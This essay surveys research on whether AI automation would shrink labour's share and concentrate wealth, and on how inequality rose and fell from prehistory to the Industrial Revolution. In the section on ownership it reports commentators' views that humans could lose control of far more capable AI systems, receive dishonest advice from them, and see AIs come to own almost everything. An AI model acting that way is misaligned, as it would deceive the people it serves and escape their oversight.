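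High physical productivity would not guarantee high financial returns either. In the same interview, Trammell imagined a robot that could produce 100 more robots within a year. If the price of robots fell almost as fast as their number grew, their owner could buy only slightly more of the things people want to consume.

The last row of the table shows that a worker whom a machine can replace exactly is still worth what the machine would cost to use, and that labour's share shrinks only as the number of machines grows. Albrecht's question about accumulation therefore matters under perfect substitution too. He instead treats perfect substitution as a separate route to a labour share of zero, because he thinks labour would become worthless however little capital existed.

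Even if Albrecht is right that growth in capital would stop, inequality could reach record levels. With a capital share of 75 per cent, the American wealth Gini of 0.75 and an illustrative Gini of 0.40 for pay, the income Gini would be about 0.66 if the people with the most capital also had the highest pay. That is higher than South Africa's in 2014. Whether labour's share ends at 25 per cent or at zero matters a great deal for workers' living standards, but less for whether income becomes very unequal.

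### Whether people will still pay for human work

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AI would displace human work. He notes that 81 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later. Food became cheap, and people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have described. He expects this to happen again, partly because people value some things for having been made or done by another person. Someone trying to impress a partner, for example, would gain little from a perfect gift that any robot could produce.

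In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas makes this idea more precise. He uses the term "relational sector" for work that people value partly because a human does it, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and crafts. If AI makes other goods cheap, people will have more money left to spend on this sector. Imas relies on research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than 75 per cent of past shifts in spending between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much overall as those in the bottom fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

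Imas also ran experiments in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but a print made with AI only 21 per cent more. This suggests that buyers value a connection with a human maker, though this preference may not extend to accountancy or building. Imas concludes only that labour's share may well fall, but not to zero.

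Trammell answered this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He first shows that it could be right even if people care only a little about human work. Let a consumer's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. Prices reflect what one more unit is worth to the buyer. If L stays at 1, human services receive 9 per cent of spending when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. Their share rises because machine-made goods become so plentiful that hardly anyone would pay for more of them, while human services stay scarce.

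Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero in the long run, mainly because machines would produce new goods, and AI could invent these faster than people tire of the old ones. The invention of cars and telephones gave people new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, unable to foresee them, might have reasoned that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth now because rivals kept introducing new drinks.

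Human services also take customers' time. If machines offered far better entertainment, many people might not go to an ordinary concert even if it were free. Other scarce things, such as natural beaches and patented goods, would compete with human services for the money that automation saved. Contests such as wars, lawsuits and advertising, where success depends on having more than one's rivals, would also compete for that money.

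Finally, the preferences of the richest people could matter more than those of the typical consumer. People who never tire of owning more capital will save more than people who are happy to spend money on human company. Eventually the savers will own most of the wealth, and their choices will dominate demand. In the interview with Patel, Imas replied that rich industrialists have historically ended up spending their fortunes, often to win admiration. Trammell answered that some people do want to accumulate without limit, and that their fortunes have broken up mainly because they died and their heirs or foundations spent the money.

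Current spending does not settle the matter. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of American output, and the sector's wages make up less than 0.6 per cent. Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector would also include a doctor who delivers a diagnosis and comforts the patient while machines do everything else. But he says nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human in most jobs.

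Both men cite a study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, as Imas would expect. Hubmer also found that labour's share still fell, because new uses for capital outweighed this preference. That supports Trammell on the direction of change in recent decades, but it does not show that labour's share will fall to zero. By June 2026, Trammell called the effect of full automation on the overall capital share "ambiguous", though he still predicted that human services would remain a small part of spending.

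### Wages when machines can do everything

A worker's pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so it can rise while the share falls. If automation raises output per hour from 100 to 130 and cuts labour's share from 60 to 50 per cent, hourly pay rises from 60 to 65. Autor and Kausik estimate that such changes would raise average wages in all twelve countries they studied. They also estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

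Those estimates need caution, partly because they assume competitive markets. If the labour share falls because companies gain power over prices or pay, workers lose without any offsetting growth in output. The formula also contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so measuring capital in cents instead of dollars would change the answer. Even the fall in the labour share is in some doubt. In official figures, the American labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, but Imas mentions a study by Atkinson in which the decline disappears when the accounting rules are held constant.

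The economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what wages would be if AI could do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, or compute. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance, which does not. As compute becomes abundant, machines come to do all the bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

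Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the compute available to machines, H is the compute they would need to replicate everything workers do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labour and compute now add together, so total output is A(Q + H). Employers will pay a worker as much as the compute that the worker saves would cost, but no more. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). With H at 100, the share is 50 per cent when Q is 100, 10 per cent when Q is 900 and 1 per cent when Q is 9,900, while the wage stays the same. Supplementary work doesn't change this result much, because anyone who charged more than the cost of the compute would lose the job to a machine.

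Restrepo's figures allow a rough estimate of how far away this outcome is. A human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, and all the world's computers about 10^21. For eight billion people, H would be around 10^26 to 10^28. Total compute would have to grow by a factor of about 80,000 to 8 million to equal the human contribution. If AI needs less compute than a brain to do the same job, that point would come much sooner. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, at which labour's share would be practically zero.

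In his model, workers as a group never earn less than they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced what they had always produced, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, people work where they add most to output, so their wages outside the zone must be at least as high. The argument applies to total wages, so particular workers can still lose.

It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If production needs land, the people in the zone must compete for it with the owners of machines. Suppose landowners receive 30 per cent of income and work of all kinds receives 70 per cent, with σ between land and work equal to 1. If robots that are perfect substitutes for people increase the total amount of work tenfold on the same land, output grows fivefold, but pay for a given amount of work falls by half. Human workers' share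 of income drops from 70 to 7 per cent. The ox teams of early Mesopotamia likewise multiplied work and made land more valuable. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and because the combined income of workers and landowners would still rise, although workers who own no land might not share in that gain.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) draws a similar distinction between labour's share and wages, using a different model. In this model, AI reduces labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and AI is above 1. Wages still rise over a range that includes the values used in the calibration, but they fall if AI and labour are perfect substitutes. The two models give different results for perfect substitution because the effect on wages depends on what else production requires.

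The transition could be harder on workers than the final outcome. Restrepo finds that if compute is the main constraint, machines take over gradually and total wages rise throughout, although workers in some occupations lose income for a time. If compute is plentiful and each advance in AI suddenly lets machines do a new kind of work, wages can jump or fall suddenly. Workers whose last remaining task is automated take an immediate pay cut, while those with skills machines still lack can earn large premiums. Imas notes that after telephone companies automated their exchanges between 1920 and 1940, the operators found other work, but mostly at lower pay.

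A particularly bad case would be AI that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Many workers would lose their jobs, while output would grow too little to compensate them easily. Trammell thinks this is unlikely because machines able to replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow fast.

Falling prices would help everyone with some income. Thompson argues that if robots can do every job, everyone could have food, clothing and any service they wanted, and he asks whether it would then matter who owned the robots. But a person with no pay, capital or public support could not buy even cheap goods. *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to both sides, concludes that people without valuable labour would need transfers to survive, though in so rich an economy a very small tax could pay for them.

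### Whether today's owners would stay the owners

Wealth can become more concentrated without any fall in wages or in labour's share of income. Labour's share could also fall to zero without concentrating wealth if every resident owned an equal stake in the machines, since everyone would then receive the same income. Autor and Kausik point to Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund. They still expect a lower labour share to increase inequality in most countries, because so few people own much capital now.

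Trammell and Patel go further and predict that ownership would become steadily more concentrated among people who are already rich. Mowshowitz agrees that this follows from their premises but rejects several that they leave unstated. These are that people would remain in control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, that they would invest sensibly or at least get honest advice from those systems, and that AIs would not be allowed to own property. If AIs could own property, he argues, they would be the best investors and would eventually own almost everything. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the human share of capital to fall towards zero for similar reasons.

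Thompson also finds it odd to imagine machines that can do everything but still obey the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control of such machines, or that abundance would change people's ideas about property. History gives some reason to doubt that ownership would carry over unchanged. Han emperors forcibly moved rich families to the capital region, and abolition ended property in people. But early states also protected property and helped inequality last, so a state with a powerful new technology could make existing property claims more secure.

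Mowshowitz does not think unequal wealth would be bad in itself if everyone lived extremely well, but he worries that the rich could use their wealth to gain political power. Patel objects to the inequality even if nobody is poor. Thompson takes a position between them. He accepts that people judge their lives by comparison with others, but argues that the same human nature would keep them wanting work done by other people.

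Trammell and Patel say that the shocks that once broke up fortunes could disappear if people use AI to make the world more stable or to control what happens to their wealth after they die. Their prediction about heirs, unlike the effect of σ on the labour share, depends on that condition. They do not claim that property rights are certain to survive.

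## Did inequality rise as societies grew richer?

The inequality ceiling rises with average income, but actual inequality need not rise with it. If surplus were the main cause of inequality, societies should have become more unequal as they grew richer, and AI would probably continue the pattern. Archaeologists have tested this with house sizes, and economic historians with tax records. They disagree about whether growth usually came with rising inequality, but they have found many cases where it did not.

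### Growth and inequality in house sizes

To test the idea on societies that left no accounts, researchers need some measure of how much those societies produced. In *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, Ortman and colleagues use floor area. They found that a settlement with twice as many houses as another had about 2.2 times the total floor area, so its average house was about 11 per cent larger. Today, incomes rise with city size at nearly the same rate, while property values rise faster. This is partly why Ortman and colleagues treat past floor area as a guide to income rather than accumulated wealth.

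Storage rooms took up a smaller share of larger houses, which supports this reading. Rich households probably turned surplus crops into coins, valuables or favours that others owed them, none of which needs much space. *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia* adds that building a house takes sustained labour and materials, so its size reflects what a household expects to produce over many years rather than one good harvest.

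Ortman and colleagues then compared inequality with the number of houses in a settlement, their average size, and their average size after removing the effect of settlement size. Inequality tended to be higher where each of these measures was higher, but they left most of the variation in inequality unexplained. This modest link also needs some caution because the researchers calculated inequality and average house size from the same houses. One mansion raises both the average floor area and the Gini, although the researchers reduced this problem by using logarithms.

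Growth raises inequality when richer households grow faster than the rest. To measure this, Ortman and colleagues use the covariance between house size and growth in house size. For each household, they multiply the difference between its house size and the average by the difference between its growth and the average, then average the results. The covariance is positive if large houses grow faster and negative if small ones do.

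Suppose a village has two households, one with 40 square metres and the other with 80. The average can rise from 60 to 90 square metres in very different ways. The covariances below use logarithms, following the researchers' method.

| Kind of growth | Smaller house | Larger house | Gini | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 40 | 80 | 0.17 | |
| Both grow by half | 60 | 120 | 0.17 | 0 |
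| The smaller house grows faster | 80 | 100 | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| The larger house grows faster | 45 | 135 | 0.25 | +0.07 |

Because archaeologists can rarely follow a family across centuries, the researchers sorted the houses of each region and period into ten groups by size and compared each group with its counterpart in the next period. Inequality rose where the covariance between a group's house size and its growth was positive and fell where it was negative, as the arithmetic requires. But the covariance was unrelated to growth in average house size, which was no faster in regions where the largest houses gained most than in regions where the smallest did.

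In several places, houses became larger and more equal in size at the same time. This happened in Archaic Greece, in the Maya region before its Classic period, among the Cucuteni farmers of Ukraine, in the central Andes before the Inka empire, and around Cahokia. Scholars have credited inclusive institutions for the change in Greece, but nobody has closely examined whether they explain the other cases. Mohenjo-daro may be another example. The archaeologist Danika Parikh told National Geographic that its house sizes changed while commercial activity in the streets increased, though she called the city exceptional.

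Ortman and colleagues recommend policies that stop growth from favouring households that are already richer. Their data show that growth and greater equality are compatible, but include no direct measure of policy, so they can't show which policies would work. Nor can comparing the ten groups over time show whether families moved between them. The largest houses in two successive periods may have belonged to different families, so the rich could have grown richer as a group even if particular rich families did not.

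### The delay after farming began

Kohler and colleagues dated each site by the number of years since farming became common in its area, rather than by calendar year, because farming began at different times in different places.

| Years since farming became common | Sites | Average housing Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or without it | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0 to 1,500 | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500 to 3,000 | 335 | 0.33 |
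| 3,000 to 4,500 | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 | 103 | 0.37 |

Almost all of the increase in inequality came from settlements that belonged to a hierarchy of larger and smaller places. Farming hamlets outside such hierarchies kept a Gini of about 0.25 for thousands of years. Within hierarchies, inequality rose most in the top-ranked settlements. Between the spread of farming and the rise of large empires, their Gini was on average about 0.10 higher than that of bottom-ranked settlements, and the gap tended to widen.

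Kohler and colleagues suggest that some households in the leading settlements could benefit from trade, tribute and political influence. The richest and poorest families may both have moved there, leaving smaller settlements more equal. People who moved also left the neighbours they had shared food with, which may have weakened the customs that kept wealth level. In this explanation, surplus matters because a large settlement needs food from elsewhere, but inequality also depends on where people lived and whom they dealt with.

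The averages partly reflect which places archaeologists have dug. Central Mexico supplies 107 of the 335 sites in the third row, Britain supplies 157 of the 241 in the fourth, and the last row has no American sites. Inequality also did not rise everywhere. In the fourth century BCE, more than 6,000 years after farming became common in the region, the Greek towns of Halieis and Olynthos had housing Ginis of only 0.10 and 0.18.

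Technologies that raised output also had different effects on inequality. It was higher where people rode horses but lower where they smelted iron, after allowing for other differences between sites. Cheap iron tools may have helped poor farmers more than elites. Iron weapons may also have let rulers arm many more ordinary men, who could then demand better treatment. But in the first 1,500 years after farming became common, inequality was higher at sites with iron. Kohler and colleagues think iron may still have been too rare to help most people, so the effect of a technology could depend on how many people can use it.

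In *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, Kerig and colleagues compared house sizes in nine regions during the 2,000 years before and after each of three innovations became common: growing crops, keeping animals and using animals for traction. Median Ginis were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. The estimates faintly suggest that inequality rose after people began growing crops and fell after the other two changes, but all of them are too uncertain to rule out no change.

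The result for traction fits poorly with the theory that the ox-drawn plough made farming societies unequal. Kerig and colleagues suggest that where land was plentiful, the number of ox teams determined farm size, so farms often became equal. Bowles and Fochesato argue that only a few families had the resources for a team, which would have made farms less equal. We can't tell from house sizes which explanation is right, because a family with three times its neighbour's land might have lived in a similar house. A 2,000-year window also combines the first use of cattle on small plots with the later use of specialised oxen.

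Early farmers may have responded to higher productivity by working less, or by eating or sharing the extra food. In six farming communities in New Guinea, the average housing Gini was 0.25. In the more intensively farmed parts of the island, "big men" controlled many pigs and shell valuables but gained influence by giving them away, so their houses were not much larger than other people's. Kerig and colleagues conclude that higher productivity is necessary but not sufficient for greater inequality.

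In one part of Europe, low inequality appears to have lasted far longer than 2,000 years. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* reports an average housing Gini of 0.210 for early prehistoric sites and 0.202 for later ones. But there is almost no evidence from about 3800 to 2000 BCE, so inequality could have risen and fallen again in that time.

### Six thousand years without a clear trend

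*Technology, institutions, and wealth inequality* (Fochesato and Bowles, 2024) covers a longer period, and its evidence fits the surplus view least well. It compiles 431 estimates from the past 12,000 years and finds effectively no trend in wealth inequality over the last 6,000, although population, wealth and surplus all grew enormously.

They corrected every estimate for missing poor people, different assets and other problems, so that all of them measure household wealth in a community of 1,000 households. They recalculated each Gini 10,000 times with different plausible corrections to get a range for it.

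Fochesato and Bowles disagree with Kohler and colleagues partly because they cover different periods. The housing project covers thousands of years of fairly equal villages. It includes many sites from Roman Britain, but its researchers did not systematically collect data from after about 1 CE in Eurasia or 1500 CE in the Americas. The flat period that Fochesato and Bowles describe runs from around 4000 BCE into the industrial age. Both groups find low inequality among early farmers and higher inequality later. They still disagree about the four millennia before 1 CE, when Kohler and colleagues see inequality continuing to rise, especially in the leading settlements.

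Income inequality and wealth inequality may also have changed differently. House sizes track income more closely than wealth, and the inequality ceiling applies to income but not to wealth. Income inequality could therefore rise further as the surplus grew, while wealth inequality could already have been high.

The corrections explain much of the difference in level. The average correction for house size is an increase of 52 per cent, which would raise the highest average in the table above from 0.37 to 0.56. If 30 per cent of all households also owned nothing and left no houses for archaeologists to find, the Gini would be 0.69. A housing Gini below 0.4 and a wealth Gini of about 0.7 could therefore describe the same society.

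But the flat trend depends on these corrections, because prehistoric estimates come mainly from houses and graves and later ones from written records. A house-size Gini of 0.45 becomes 0.68 with the average correction, close to the average of 0.695 for later states without large-scale slavery. With the smallest plausible correction it would be 0.37, and with the largest 0.96. Wealth inequality would have risen considerably since the Bronze Age if the smallest correction were right for most early sites, and fallen if the largest were. In their later study of these errors, Fochesato and Bowles found that the likely range for an archaeological Gini was 0.37 wide on average, compared with 0.10 for a historical one. Their evidence shows that wealth inequality did not grow in step with the surplus, but it is too imprecise to show that inequality stayed the same.

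### Early modern Europe, with and without growth

Long rises and falls in inequality can cancel out over several thousand years. Tax records allow a closer look at the last seven centuries, at least in the West. *Inequality in history* (Alfani, 2024) finds that income and wealth inequality rose for most of that time. The main exceptions were the century or so after the Black Death and the years from the First World War to the mid-1970s.

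Wealth inequality kept rising in three Italian states after their economies stopped growing, which suggests that growth did not cause the long rise. The Florentine state stagnated from the early sixteenth century. Venice fell behind northern competitors and suffered badly from a plague in 1630 and a long war over Crete. Savoy and Piedmont, in the north-west, went through the same plague and then a civil war. Inequality also rose in England, whose economy was growing. Around 1700, the average wealth Gini for the Italian states was about 0.80, up from just over 0.62 in the decades after the Black Death. Germany was the main exception, as its Gini fell from just under 0.68 in 1600 to 0.59 in 1700.

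Alfani attributes much of the increase to taxes that took a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. European states needed more revenue as armies grew and weapons became more expensive, whether or not their economies were growing. The table gives estimates for the Republic of Venice.

| Year | Tax on the poorest 10 per cent | Tax on the richest 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| About 1550 | 5.4–6.0% of income | 3.9–4.4% of income |
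| About 1750 | 9.3–10.3% of income | 6.6–7.6% of income |

In 1750, the gap in tax rates would have raised the ratio of a rich household's income to a poor household's by only about 3 per cent. Taxation could still have mattered a great deal over two centuries if rich families saved and invested what they kept, as Alfani argues. But the rates alone do not show that taxation was the main cause of rising inequality.

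In northern and western Europe, greater equality may even have come before growth. Fochesato and Bowles report that wealth became more equal there after the plagues of the fourteenth century, before the region's output per person pulled ahead of the south's. They attribute the change to institutions that developed while labour was scarce and lasted after the shortage ended. This sequence is the reverse of what the surplus view would predict, though it does not prove that equality caused the growth.

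### Kuznets's curve and Milanovic's waves

In 1955, the economist Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country industrialises. The movement of workers from farms to cities can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose every farm worker earns 50 and every city worker earns 100. Average income rises as workers move to the city. The Gini coefficient is zero while everyone farms, 0.08 when a tenth of workers have moved, and 0.17 when four-tenths have. It then falls to 0.05 when nine-tenths have moved and to zero when everyone has.

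Kuznets described his argument as "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation", but many economists came to treat it as a general rule. Alfani considers it obsolete. Inequality had been rising for centuries before factories appeared, including in places without growth. Researchers now explain its fall in the twentieth century mainly by war and progressive taxation. It rose again after about 1980, much more in English-speaking countries than in continental Europe, although economies in both grew at similar rates.

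Milanovic tried to keep part of Kuznets's hypothesis by replacing the single curve with a series of waves. In his account, plagues, wars and discoveries moved inequality up and down before the Industrial Revolution, with no systematic link to average income. Since then, technological change and the movement of workers between industries have produced more regular waves. *Long-term wage inequality in imperial China* calls this a "salvage attempt" and says that researchers now tend to discard the hypothesis altogether.

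Alfani objects to the waves because one that rose from about 1450 and ended in the 1970s would have lasted more than five centuries. He argues that inequality almost always rose between catastrophes, and that calling this a wave encourages people to expect a fall that may never come. Kohler and colleagues object to the claim that there was no pattern before industrialization. In Asia and Europe, houses became larger and more unequal over thousands of years. North America did not fit this pattern, partly because Iroquoian villages had very large houses of similar size. Kohler and colleagues also see a parallel with Kuznets, because people in prehistory moved from small settlements to large ones much as later workers moved from farms to cities.

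Evidence on modern growth gives even less support to the idea that richer societies must be more unequal. Piketty, Robilliard and colleagues (2025), in *Equality and Development*, compared all regions of the world between 1800 and 2025 and found that greater equality went with higher productivity in the long run. They attribute this to wider access to education, public services and democratic participation. Causation could also run the other way, since rich countries can more easily afford schools and public services, but in either case the most productive societies did not become the most unequal.

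### What a Gini coefficient can miss

All these comparisons depend on a Gini measuring much the same thing in a prehistoric village as in a modern state. In *The mismeasure of human history?*, the archaeologist Wengrow doubts that it does. Iroquoian peoples and the peoples of the Pacific Northwest Coast both built large longhouses with plenty of storage, so their house sizes might give similar Ginis. But among the Iroquoians, groups of women managed the food and other household wealth, while a Northwest Coast house could contain nobles, commoners and hereditary slaves.

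Wengrow cites the historian Leland Donald, who estimated that perhaps a quarter of the people on the Northwest Coast were enslaved, a share similar to the Roman Empire's. Archaeologists have traced slavery there back almost 4,000 years. These societies lived by fishing, hunting and gathering, so neither farming nor the plough can explain their inequality. Wengrow accepts that good fishing places may have worked somewhat like scarce land, but he argues that the main cause was a labour shortage created by nobles and commoners who refused to do manual work.

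The housing database offers some support for this criticism. It includes 16 early settlements from the Northwest Coast, and their Ginis go no higher than 0.38, which is ordinary for a farming society. If a quarter of the people in such a settlement owned nothing and lived in other people's houses, counting them would raise a Gini of 0.38 to 0.54. Ortman and colleagues found no sign that larger or more complex households make house sizes systematically more unequal, but their test did not address whether some residents owned others.

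Grave goods can mislead in the opposite direction. In north-western California, people buried a chief's treasures with him so that his descendants would have to make their own fortunes. An archaeologist might take such a grave as evidence of inherited wealth, although the burial was meant to prevent inheritance. Wengrow also notes that much African wealth consisted of cattle, and that in parts of North America people owned and inherited the right to perform a ritual or grow a crop. Measuring inequality by house size could miss both kinds of wealth. He welcomes the finding that farming did not in itself create wealth inequality, but thinks that the focus on the plough neglects conquest and plunder.

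In *The Origin & Future of Economic Inequality*, the economist DeLong finds it hard to believe that inequality stayed constant after 3000 BCE. Since then, people have transformed how they produce goods, communicate, and dominate one another. If none of this affected the Gini coefficient, he suspects that it is a poor summary of how people lived. Two societies can have the same distribution of wealth even if the elite in one needs far more violence to maintain it.

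DeLong also objects that the Gini gives every pair of people equal weight, though some people deal with each other much more than others do. Suppose a village has one rich person and nine poor ones. If everyone deals equally with everyone else, 9 of the 45 relationships, or 20 per cent, are between rich and poor. If the poor deal only with the rich person, who is their landlord, employer and judge, every relationship is between rich and poor, but the Gini is the same.

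These criticisms are more about how to interpret the numbers than whether they are correct. DeLong offers no alternative measurements, and offsetting changes could also explain the lack of a trend. Bowles and Fochesato themselves warn that differences in material wealth do not measure the inequality people experienced, especially where material wealth mattered little. A constant wealth Gini is therefore evidence against the claim that surplus steadily concentrates ownership, but we can infer little from it about whether rich people had more or less power over others.

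### A constant Gini at higher incomes

The absolute gap between rich and poor can also grow without limit while the Gini stays constant. The average income gap between two randomly chosen people is twice the Gini times average income. With a Gini of 0.40, that gap is 800 when average income is 1,000 and 80,000 when it is 100,000.

If AI raised everyone's income tenfold, a person with 20,000 a year would have 200,000, and a person with 200,000 would have 2 million. The gap between them would grow from 180,000 to 1.8 million, although the richer person would still have ten times as much. To keep the average gap from growing, the Gini coefficient would have to fall from 0.40 to 0.04, lower than in any country today.

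This growth would greatly improve the poorer person's living standards, but it could also leave them with less power, depending partly on what the rich can buy. If wages and fortunes both rise tenfold, the rich can hire no more guards, lawyers or campaign workers than before. But if machines can do the same work and their price does not rise, the rich can buy ten times as much of it.

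## What lowered inequality once it was high?

Alfani identifies two long falls in Western inequality, one after the Black Death and one after the outbreak of the First World War. The historian Walter Scheidel (2017) argues in *Throughout history, only violent and catastrophic events have significantly cut inequality* that every major fall in inequality on record followed mass violence or disease, and that peaceful reform has never achieved a comparable reduction. If he is right, a society that lets inequality rise can't count on reducing it later by voting.

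### Scheidel's four levellers

Scheidel names four forces that destroyed the fortunes of the rich. The table adds the condition that each one seems to have relied on.

| Leveller | Main examples | How it reduced inequality | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mobilisation war | The two world wars | Destruction, inflation and very high taxes on the rich | Armies and factories that needed much of the population |
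| Revolution | Communist revolutions after 1917 | Seizure and redistribution of property | A movement strong enough to overpower owners and the state |
| State collapse | Old Kingdom Egypt, the Akkadian empire | Loss of the offices and protection that made elites rich | An elite whose wealth depended on the state |
| Plague | The Black Death | Higher wages and lower rents | Production that needed workers who were free to bargain |

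Less extreme violent conflict did little to lower inequality. Most wars either enriched the victors or had no predictable effect, peasant revolts usually failed, and civil wars in developing countries tend to increase income inequality. Scheidel also finds that land reform reduced inequality most when backed by violence or the threat of it, and that the effects of financial crises soon passed. His best candidate for a peaceful decline in inequality is Latin America in the early 2000s, where the decline was modest.

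In *Beyond technology and wages*, Scheidel (2021) uses Japan and Russia to argue that power mattered more to inequality than the stage of industrial development. Japan had export industries both before and after the Second World War, but inequality there rose into the late 1930s, collapsed during and just after the war, and then stayed very low for decades. Russia industrialised under both the last tsars and the Soviets, yet inequality was high under the tsars, much lower under communism, and very high again after 1991.

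The historian Daniel Hoyer (2018), in *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account*, accepts that violence and levelling are linked but objects that Scheidel mostly collects cases that support this. Testing the link properly would also mean checking whether inequality stayed high wherever there was no shock, and whether shocks consistently reduced it. Portugal became much more equal during the Second World War, although it largely escaped the fighting, and several Latin American countries became more equal for a time in the 1950s and 1960s. Hoyer also points out that Scheidel judges schooling, debt relief, welfare spending and other reforms one at a time, whereas a country that combined them and kept them up for decades might reduce inequality in a way that no single reform could.

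Recent crises have not reduced inequality much either. In the United States, the richest tenth's share of wealth rose from 67.9 per cent in 2000 to 70.7 per cent in 2021, a period that included a financial crash and a pandemic. Alfani concludes that a catastrophe's effect on inequality depends on the institutions of the society it strikes.

Inequality in central Mexico rose after Teotihuacan fell, so state collapse does not always lower inequality, though Scheidel considers it the most reliable leveller of all. The archaeologist Michael Smith calculated a Gini of only 0.12 from the city's house sizes, which he at first thought was a mistake, according to the newspaper El Universal. He expects a larger dataset to raise the figure somewhat. *What Happened after the Fall of Teotihuacan?* (Manzanilla 2025) links the city's fall to an internal revolt and a great fire between 550 and 570 CE, after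 which people scattered and rival towns competed by force.

Scheidel's own mechanism could explain both this case and the opposite case, Britain after Roman rule. A state's collapse ruins the rich if the state had been making them rich, but lets them accumulate more if it had been holding them back.

### The Black Death and the price of labour

Between 1347 and 1352, plague killed about half the population of Europe but left land and buildings intact. Suppose landowners had received 30 per cent of income and workers 70 per cent, and the elasticity of substitution between land and labour was 1. If half the workers die, output and rent per hectare both fall by 38 per cent, while the wage rises by 23 per cent because each survivor has twice as much land to work. A landlord who used to earn ten times as much as a worker now earns five times as much.

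Something like this happened in parts of western Europe, where lords had already lost much of their control over where people worked. Real wages rose, rural workers won better contracts, and the extra pay for skilled work shrank. For a few years, many people could afford to buy property for the first time. Plenty of land was also for sale, since survivors had inherited more than they could farm and hired help had become expensive. In many regions, heirs customarily divided estates evenly, which broke up large holdings into small plots that they were willing to sell.

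Wealth became more equal as a result. In Italy, the Gini fell from just over 0.7 in about 1300 to 0.62–0.63 in the decades after the plague. In Toulouse, it fell from about 0.75 in 1335 to about 0.61 in 1398.

Scarce labour helped workers only where they could refuse a bad offer. In central and eastern Europe, landlords cooperated to stop peasants from moving to better-paying employers, which pushed many of them into serfdom. Egypt's Mamluk rulers used violence to make peasants pay the old rents. In central Mexico, epidemics killed much of the population in the sixteenth century, but Spanish colonisers held wages down for decades, and pay rose steeply only after they relaxed their controls in the seventeenth. Scheidel concludes that the outcome depended on whether elites could control workers.

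Employers could also replace free workers. Scheidel has argued that free workers were relatively expensive in classical Greece and the Roman Republic, partly because so many men served as soldiers, and that this encouraged the rich to buy enslaved workers instead. Military service had strengthened citizens' bargaining position, but it also helped create competition from enslaved workers, which held down free people's pay.

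Even in Italy, the plague of 1630 did not repeat the earlier levelling. It killed about 35 per cent of the population in the north, yet wealth inequality kept rising. Alfani gives two reasons, the first being that wages did not rise. Merchants in places such as Venice, already losing ground to northern competitors, moved much of their money from manufacturing into land after the plague, so demand for workers fell along with the supply.

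The second is that rich families had changed how they passed on property. Plague kept returning after the Black Death, and families protected their estates with entails, legal arrangements that required each generation to hand on the bulk of the estate intact. In Tuscany, entails were rare before 1348 and common by the late fifteenth century. If a 90-hectare estate is divided equally among three heirs, and each of them divides their share equally among three more, it becomes nine farms of 10 hectares. Under an entail, most of the estate stays together however many relatives die. In the inheritance model, entails raise β, the transmission of wealth from parents to children.

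Inequality fell in seventeenth-century Germany, which had the same plague but also the Thirty Years' War. To separate the two effects, Alfani and his colleagues compared Germany with Savoy and Piedmont, which suffered similarly from plague but saw little fighting on their own territory. They attribute most of the German fall to the war. Alfani knows of no other European war before 1914 that destroyed enough to reduce inequality. Wars usually raised it, because governments paid for them with taxes that fell most heavily on the poor.

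Population growth was one reason the gains from the Black Death faded in some places. As numbers recovered, labour became plentiful again, and wages and rents returned to their earlier balance. In northern and western Europe, the lasting institutional changes that Fochesato and Bowles describe may have preserved more of the gains. But inequality rose in early modern England too, so these changes may have only slowed its return.

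### Wages during the Industrial Revolution

In industrial Britain, labour became more valuable without a plague, but workers waited a long time to benefit. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names the delay after Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the average real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

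In Allen's explanation, the new technology needed a lot of capital, which was scarce at first. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners invested part of these profits in more equipment, which later made workers more productive. Once there was enough capital for the new methods, wages grew in line with output. Other historians blame the earlier lag in wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen doubts that these mattered much, because his model reproduces both the lag and the later wage growth without them.

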